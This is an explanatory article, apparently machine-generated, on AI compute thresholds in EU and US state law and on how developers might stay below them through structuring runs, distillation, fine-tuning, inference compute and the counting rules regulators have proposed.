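# Evading AI compute thresholds by splitting training runs, distilling models and fine-tuning existing ones

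## Compute thresholds and what crossing one requires

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law or proposed law, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on legal duties. The threshold applies to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the developer uses to train the model. The European Union and three American states have enacted such thresholds. Depending on the law, a developer that crosses one may have to notify an authority, file a statement about itself, publish safety documents or report accidents.

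These laws rest largely on the assumption that nobody can build a model with the most dangerous capabilities without crossing the compute threshold. A developer might try to evade the threshold by splitting training into runs that each stay below it, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or starting from a model that someone else has published. Whether any of these methods works depends on what compute each law counts and whom it applies to.

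### Training a model and counting the operations

A large language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This stage gives the model its general abilities and has usually used most of the compute.

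Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on much less data. The developer may supply examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. Distillation is training one model (the student) on the outputs or internal scores of another (the teacher). An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to download and modify, so other people can continue training it.

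Compute thresholds are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a basic piece of arithmetic on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled.

For the usual kind of language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

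C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and about 38% of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

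Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process any given token, so for these models N in the formula has to be the number active per token. The formula also covers only the training passes. A developer may use a great deal of additional computation to generate training data or to run the attempts that reinforcement learning requires, and whether that counts toward the total depends on what "cumulative" means in a given law.

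A second method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the job achieves, and the training time. A cluster of 16,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 69 days to perform the Llama computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that providers report both estimates, because a large gap between them would give the regulator a reason to look closer.

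### The thresholds and their duties

The table sets out the main thresholds as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duty on crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Report to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission within two weeks | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report when deploying the model | In force since January 2026 |
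| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California; large developers also file a disclosure statement | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26, with revenue above $500 million | Disclosure to the state, then a safety framework and audits | In force from January 2027, in stages |
| Treaty proposal of Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | None: training above the cap is forbidden | Proposal |

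President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained what Pistillo and colleagues call the first living example of a compute threshold. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and had a separate trigger for very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, had already adopted the 10^26 threshold, and its final version added the condition that training cost more than $100 million. The three state laws passed since the veto all use 10^26.

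The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It is then classified as a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A provider that stays below the threshold may still face these duties, because the Commission can also classify models below it as having systemic risk.

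The two-week notification period can start before the model is trained. Developers have to plan purchases of computing power on this scale, and Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know a model will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. The Commission might therefore receive notice of a model that does not yet exist. Such a notice has limited value for judging risk, so Erben and colleagues propose further submissions once training is complete and again once the model is final.

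California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes both the original run and later fine-tuning. When a frontier developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident puts someone's life in imminent danger, the developer must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

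Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as "large frontier developers" and have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes, according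 to the National Law Review.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the European notice. A company that passes 10^26 operations in California does not have to tell the state when it does so, and if it has modest revenue and never deploys the model, the state may learn of it only after an accident.

New York comes closer to having a register. Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law and removed the original act's clause on distilled models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The compute and revenue thresholds and most of the duties match California's, but New York allows only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

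New York's main addition is a disclosure statement, which a large frontier developer must file with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The developer must renew the statement every two years or when its ownership changes. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, and the department will publish a list of those that have filed. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the statement gives the developer's business names, its addresses and, for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. It doesn't cover particular models or the compute behind them, so the state will still depend on each company to work out whether it must file. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that businesses that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models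 fall outside the definition.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026). These companies must make disclosures to the state starting on 1 January 2027. Starting a year later, they must also maintain a safety framework and undergo audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

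### Whether the state laws will last

Congress could override, or preempt, all three state laws, and the Trump administration wants it to. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding these laws would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

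A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Senate draft in September would go further, overriding state AI laws and giving the federal government power to stop a model's release, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

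None of these had become law by early December. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) still treats the three state laws as the US rules for frontier models. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, though they think the new Congress could produce a federal standard. For now, developers in the United States have to plan for a threshold of 10^26 operations.

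### The strictest proposal

A treaty drafted by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025 aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI prematurely. It would monitor training runs based on their compute and ban those above 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times that much compute to train. Under the cap, a developer could still train a model of 10 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, according to the 6ND formula.

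The treaty would also require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, data-centre chips introduced in 2022. Sixteen of them fit in two ordinary servers. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a training job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The threshold is therefore low enough that a single unregistered cluster would be too slow to break the cap in any useful time, and inspectors could concentrate on larger clusters.

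### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators wanted a test they could apply before a model was released to the public. A model's capabilities are hard to establish at that stage and impossible to establish before training. Compute is easier to determine because the developer has to budget for it in advance and can calculate the total when training ends.

In principle, outsiders can also check the figure. They can estimate it roughly from the number and type of chips and how long the chips ran. A cloud company that rents out the chips has some of this information without needing to see its customer's code or data. But Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives legal authority to demand such records, and they doubt that regulators can reliably find undeclared training runs without new laws or international agreements.

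Compute also tracks cost. Training a leading model takes specialised hardware and many millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities, individual researchers and most small companies. Pistillo and colleagues consider this one of the measure's main attractions.

The link between compute and capability is looser. Erben and colleagues cite data from the research group Epoch AI on 231 language models, in which the larger training runs predicted text more accurately. Compute also gives some indication of average performance across many tasks, but it is a poor guide to performance on any particular task. This is a problem for a regulator worried about a specific capability, such as assistance with biological weapons. Fine-tuning can improve specific skills at modest cost. As methods improve, developers need less compute for the same result, so models below a fixed threshold become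 steadily more capable.

Pistillo and colleagues would use a threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it. Erben and colleagues would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. They recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. That would reduce regulators' work, but it would also let a developer use ten times as much compute before reaching the threshold.

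Erben and colleagues argue that compute thresholds resist circumvention because a developer who cuts training compute also limits what the model can do, at least under current training methods. But they warn that any legal definition of cumulative compute gives developers an incentive to find designs that meet its wording while defeating its purpose. The first claim holds only to the extent that developers have no other method that reaches the same capability with less compute, or that the law counts the compute such a method relies on.

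## What counts as evading a threshold

A developer evades a compute threshold if it deliberately avoids the duties attached to the threshold but still obtains a model as capable as those the legislature meant to cover. A developer can escape the duties in four ways, only two of which count as evasion.

One way to stay below a threshold is to use better algorithms. A more efficient training method lets a developer get the same result with less compute, whether or not any law exists. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes this as an incremental progression of techniques "rather than an active circumvention".

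A developer can also lawfully stay below a threshold to avoid the duties it triggers. Suppose a company plans to use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, looks at the duties that would follow, and uses 9 × 10^25 instead. It avoids the duties but ends up with a weaker model. A legislature that sets a threshold leaves companies free to make that choice.

Compute structuring means dividing or altering computing jobs to stay below a threshold. The term comes from banking, where some customers split cash deposits so that each is smaller than the amount a bank must report. A developer that does this keeps the capability while the official compute total stays low, which is evasion even if the wording of the law permits it.

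The last way to evade a threshold is to cross it without reporting it, which clearly breaks the law. Better drafting of the law cannot prevent this, so the authority has to detect it.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) take a broader view in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treating any technique that saves training compute while preserving capability as a possible loophole, whatever the developer's motive. This suits someone deciding what a law should cover, since an unregistered model is equally dangerous whether or not its developer meant to evade the threshold. Motive matters more for setting penalties and choosing a remedy. A regulator can respond to better algorithms by lowering the threshold, but a developer could still structure its compute to fit under the new one.

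### A laboratory that trains efficiently for commercial reasons

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a good test of the definition. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold but only two-thirds of the American one. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor.

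The explanation is post-training, which is all the training after pre-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now cut pre-training to $20 million and leave post-training unchanged.

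OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. Chips were also scarce. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

None of these reasons depends on regulation. No American threshold was in force when GPT-5 came out, because President Trump had revoked the federal one and California's had not yet taken effect. OpenAI therefore did not evade an American threshold, although GPT-5 was one of the world's leading models and was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

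A useful test for evasion is whether the developer would have trained the model in the same way without the threshold. Cohere, which develops models itself, warned in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that thresholds could encourage developers to game them. The test is harder to apply when motives are mixed, and a company gaming a threshold could often point to a commercial reason as well, because methods that reduce training compute also save money. The best evidence of evasion would be an arrangement that costs more or takes longer than the usual method and has no benefit except a lower compute count. In other cases, a regulator would probably need the company's internal documents to prove intent.

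Outsiders can't always tell which side of a threshold a model falls on. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than the GPT-5 estimate, even though it believes GPT-4.5 very likely used more. The GPT-4.5 figure comes from benchmark scores, and such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The leading models of 2026 were probably trained with far more than 10^26 FLOP of compute. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, informally estimates about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. The estimate assumes that a company ran the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips for three months at 40% of their top speed. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

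### The argument that evasion defeats registration

For evasion to defeat a registration rule, the following would have to be true:

1. A developer can obtain a dangerous capability with less counted compute than the threshold.
2. Some actor has both the motive and the means to do so.
3. The wording of the rule does not count what that actor did.
4. The authority does not find out.

Premises 3 and 4 can partly substitute for each other. A developer has to conceal what it did if the law counts it, but otherwise owes no notice and has nothing to hide. In the EU, a gap in the law's wording may not be enough, because the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The developer also needs the Commission to know too little about the model to use that power.

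Only some kinds of actors may have both the motive and the means to evade a threshold. At 40% of their top speed, about 3,200 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in three months. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 32,000.

Large laboratories could evade a threshold but usually have little reason to. Publishing documents and reporting incidents costs little compared with a training run, and a company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer under California law. Such a company might still want to hide a particular model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains an "incognito" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller one for sale. This would work only if the authority did not check for unreleased models.

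A small company has more to gain from evading a threshold, because compliance would take up a larger share of its budget. In the United States, however, it has fewer duties to evade, since the three state laws reserve their heaviest ones for companies with revenue above $500 million. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Anthropic's chief executive, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $10 million. Many small companies could not afford this and would more likely build on another developer's model.

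Some foreign laboratories have the means to evade a threshold. The five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model for cyber capabilities, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. But a foreign laboratory that doesn't want access to the market where a threshold applies has no reason to evade it, because it can ignore the law.

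A criminal group would not register, but it is also unlikely to have thousands of advanced chips for months. Fine-tuning an open-weight model or misusing a commercial one would be easier. Registration can still help if it makes the original developer assess the model before release.

The companies most likely to have both the motive and the means to evade a threshold therefore seem to be medium-sized or foreign ones that want to sell in a regulated market and find the duties expensive to meet. If the compute needed for a given capability falls, more companies will be in that position.

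### Better algorithms

Researchers often describe progress in training methods in terms of effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If training methods become ten times as efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP can achieve what previously took 10^26 FLOP, but the threshold is still based only on the number of physical operations.

Estimates of the annual gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts it at roughly two to six times. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of ten times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted the treaty with the 10^24 cap, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It looks at the model that reached each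 level of capability with the least compute and finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates into a gain of about 2.5 times a year, giving most weight to savings in running models rather than training them.

| Source | Annual efficiency gain | Time for the required compute to fall tenfold |
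|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 2.5 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× (range 2–50×) | 1 year (range 7 months to 3.3 years) |
| MIRI | 16–60× | 7 to 10 months |

What a threshold covers depends heavily on which of these rates is right. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency has since improved tenfold each year, a developer could match that model in December 2026 with about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. If it has improved threefold each year, the developer would need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, still below the American threshold. If it has only doubled each year, the developer would need about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the American threshold would still cover the model.

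The evidence behind the rates is weak. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, and Epoch AI notes that some trend lines rest on only a few models. Developers may also train models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real tasks. Better data, including data produced by other models, may explain much of the improvement. If so, some of the apparent savings come from not counting the compute those other models used.

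The gains may also be smaller for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. Epoch AI reports that, in the experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Applying such results to current models means extrapolating across many orders of magnitude.

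If this pattern holds, someone with a few chips benefits much less from new methods than a large laboratory does. This is less reassuring about a developer just below 10^26, because a run of that size is still enormous. The pattern could also change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up, and that a lasting limit on compute could lead them to find methods suited to small ones.

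Regulators can lower a threshold as training becomes more efficient, but *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that developers would eventually be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. In its extreme case, a single consumer chip would be enough, and governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. Lower thresholds also cover more developers who pose little risk, which is one reason Heim and Koessler are unsure whether thresholds should be raised or lowered.

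The largest training runs use about five times as much compute each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Models that stay below a fixed threshold can therefore become more capable each year and still fall further behind the leaders. That may be acceptable if a law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, but it is a problem if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

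### Inference compute

Inference means using a trained model to produce answers. A user can improve the results by using more compute at this stage, for example by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, neither the AI Act nor the revoked executive order appears to count this compute toward its threshold.

By one estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. The benefit then usually levels off. In mathematics and coding it continues, and 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the usual amount can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. This is probably because a computer can often check a proof or run a program, which makes it easier to pick out the one good answer among many. Checking a proposed biological experiment,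 by contrast, may take weeks in a laboratory.

Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many companies would use this method to get round a threshold, because it makes every request more expensive. That is a serious obstacle for a service with millions of users, but much less of one for somebody who needs a few answers. They estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses around 10^11 operations per token at inference. Generating 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would then take about 10^17 operations, or roughly four minutes on an H100 running at 40% of its top speed. Even at a tenth of that efficiency, it would take less than an hour.

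More recent evidence suggests that the method is becoming more practical. Reasoning models learn in training to make better use of long answers, and on some benchmarks they were as large an improvement as the Transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. If that continued, a task that now costs 1,000 times too much would become affordable in three to four years.

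A developer can use better algorithms or more inference without evading a threshold. Both support the first premise, that a developer can reach a given capability with less counted compute, though the size of the effect depends on the task.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

Many critics object to compute thresholds for reasons unrelated to evasion. Epoch AI raises three objections in a joint essay with writers from Google DeepMind.

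Some kinds of training add much more capability per operation than others. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although o1 also used more compute to answer each question. According to Epoch AI, using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

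Developers also use compute that a simple sum of pre-training and post-training leaves out. They run larger models to teach smaller ones or to generate training data. They also train reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

The third objection is that a model's abilities depend partly on the tools people connect to it, which add nothing to its training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a language model a much more capable programming assistant by giving it access to external tools and databases.

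Cohere argues that compute is a poor guide to capability, and that capability is a poor guide to risk, which also depends on how people use a model. It notes that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Falcon 180B. This example supports the argument less than the parameter counts suggest, because training compute also depends on the amount of training text.

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators could concentrate on a few well-known companies as long as progress depended on ever larger pre-training runs. If other methods become more important, more companies may be able to build advanced models, and regulators will have to decide which companies to examine.

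Heim and Koessler agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Like Pistillo and colleagues, they argue that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter. Evaluations of the models it selects then help determine what safeguards those models need. Capability tests and user numbers come too late to serve as the initial filter. Epoch AI accepts much of this, and expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models that use the most compute.

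The reply works well for harmless models that cross the threshold, because further evaluation can show that they need few safeguards. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which may never get that evaluation. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and rely partly on other laws to address them. The Commission's power to classify models below the European threshold could also help if it learns about them in time.

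## Which computation is added to the total

Whether a model stays below a threshold depends on which of its developer's computations count toward the total. Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training but does not define "cumulative". The closest text to a definition is Recital 111 in the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duties itself. It covers computation used before deployment on "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model).

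Cumulative compute is therefore the sum of the compute used in every stage. A developer that spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 3 × 10^24 on fine-tuning has crossed the European threshold of 10^25, although neither stage reaches it alone. But a test based on intention could be very broad. Developers run many small experiments before a large training run, all meant to improve the eventual model, and it is unclear from the recital whether those count.

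### The Commission's counting rules

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains more detailed rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives two conflicting 2026 dates for guidelines on the same subject, though the content it describes matches the 2025 text.

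The guidelines count compute differently for two thresholds. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, a provider counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

The wider count includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it could not have selected the 10 without the rest. The count also includes the compute used to train any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as a starting point.

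A provider also need not count compute used for evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), because these only examine the model. Nor must it count research that helped only by teaching its staff something, or failed experiments in generating data. It can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which it may be unable to tell apart from other public text. Training a teacher model for distillation or an auxiliary model, such as a reward model, doesn't count either.

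The computation excluded for teacher models can be very large. If a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and uses it to generate training data for a smaller model, the smaller model's total includes the operations the teacher performed to generate the data, but not the 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher. Because public data is also excluded, a developer could remove the computation used to generate synthetic data from its total by publishing the data, although competitors could then train on it.

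A model's compute total can keep growing after its release. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as development of the same model, and expects the provider to monitor the total throughout. A provider might object that Recital 111 mentions only compute used before deployment. A different test applies to a company that modifies someone else's model. The Commission considers that company a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

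Providers may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. A reported total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore mean a true total of 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the threshold. Providers must document their assumptions, so the Commission can check them in a close case.

### California's counting clause

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total must include computing for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning ..." to an earlier model. Because integer operations count, a developer cannot keep operations out of the total by training with whole numbers, whereas the European wording leaves room to argue that this is possible.

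The clause does not mention synthetic data, abandoned experiments or merged models. It lists what the total "shall include", so the state could argue that the list is not exhaustive. A developer would still have good grounds for counting only the listed items.

It is less clear whether the total includes compute used by an earlier developer. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and company B fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The clause adds the original run to the fine-tuning and doesn't require the same company to have done both, so B's version totals 1.1 × 10^26 operations and appears to be a frontier model.

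But the duties in SB 53 apply to frontier developers, and the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. B used only 2 × 10^25 operations. On the most natural reading, B's version is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer because neither used enough compute of its own. A court could avoid this result by crediting A's compute to B, since the threshold includes the original run. That reading would also cover small companies that make minor changes to very large open-weight models.

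### A test based on the model's parameters

In their study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben and colleagues propose counting by default and excluding a computation only if it fails a test. A developer would count a computation if the answer to either of these questions is yes:

1. Does it directly update the parameters of the final model?
2. Does it create training inputs that depend on the model's current state?

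The question about parameters covers ordinary training passes. The question about the model's current state is needed for methods such as self-play. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, learned by playing against itself. For each move, it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and then trained on the result, which took about 10^11 FLOP. A rule that counted only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The search results reflected the program's level of play at the time, so they would have been much less useful for training a different model. The same is true of a language model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

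Many training methods mix compute that passes the test with compute that fails it. To make its model Tülu 405B more helpful, the Allen Institute for AI collected several models' answers to a set of prompts, used another model to grade them, and paired better answers with worse ones. It then trained Tülu to prefer the better answers, while comparing Tülu's scores with those of a frozen copy from before this stage.

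Other developers could reuse the graded pairs, so Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute that produced them. They would count the compute for training and for the frozen copy's scores, which are of no use for any other model. Together these took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used for the original model. Tülu's average score on a set of evaluations rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

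The study would use the geometric mean of a developer's hardware and 6ND estimates, which is the square root of their product, as the official figure. Across 23 models with both estimates, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. For a typical model, the geometric mean would therefore differ from each estimate by a factor of about 1.18.

However, the study's annex specifies the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower whenever the estimates differ. The choice of mean could matter in a close case. With estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, so only the geometric mean exceeds the European threshold.

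Like the Commission, Erben and colleagues count all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. They make an exception for BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with simpler operations on one-bit numbers. They suggest that the six in the 6ND formula could fall to 0.16 for BitNet models, which would reduce a total of 10^26 FLOP to 2.7 × 10^24. But they derive the 0.16 from the energy each operation uses, and using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations.

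To limit paperwork, the study proposes exempting techniques from detailed tracking if together they use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the authority asks about them. Erben and colleagues chose 20% because it is about as large as the remaining measurement error, and they argue that thresholds are concerned with tenfold differences. The exemption is reasonable for a developer far from the threshold, but a developer that wanted to stay just below it could exploit the exemption. If it tracked 9 × 10^24 FLOP and left out nearly 20% of the total, its true total would be more than 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

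The exempted compute may also give a model its most important abilities. Erben and colleagues estimate that training on example answers took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3.1 405B. But the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. If that share had been slightly smaller, the stage that improved R1's reasoning would not have needed detailed tracking. The authority could still demand the figures, but only if it knew to ask for them.

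### Experiments, merged models and teachers

Neither the guidelines nor the study would normally count the compute used in an abandoned experiment. A failed training branch may have taught the staff how to design the final run, but it left nothing in the model's parameters. The guidelines exempt an experiment only if its contribution was what people learned from it. If the developer reused the experiment's weights in the final model, the compute used to produce those weights would count.

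Developers often save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training and average several of them to get a better final model. Each checkpoint's compute total includes all the training that went into the previous one, so adding up these totals would count the same operations many times. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute added between checkpoints, which gives the total for a single run.

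They also count shared training only once when a developer merges models with a common origin. If a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes three specialised versions with another 10^24 FLOP each and merges them, the total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the base model three times would give 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Compute is harder to count when the combined models have no common origin. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. All ten supply parameters to the final model, so the study's own test gives the sum, 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend counting only the largest model's compute, 10^25 FLOP, because they think combining models mostly uses abilities the models already have. They accept that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but they see no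 evidence that this is becoming common or makes training more efficient.

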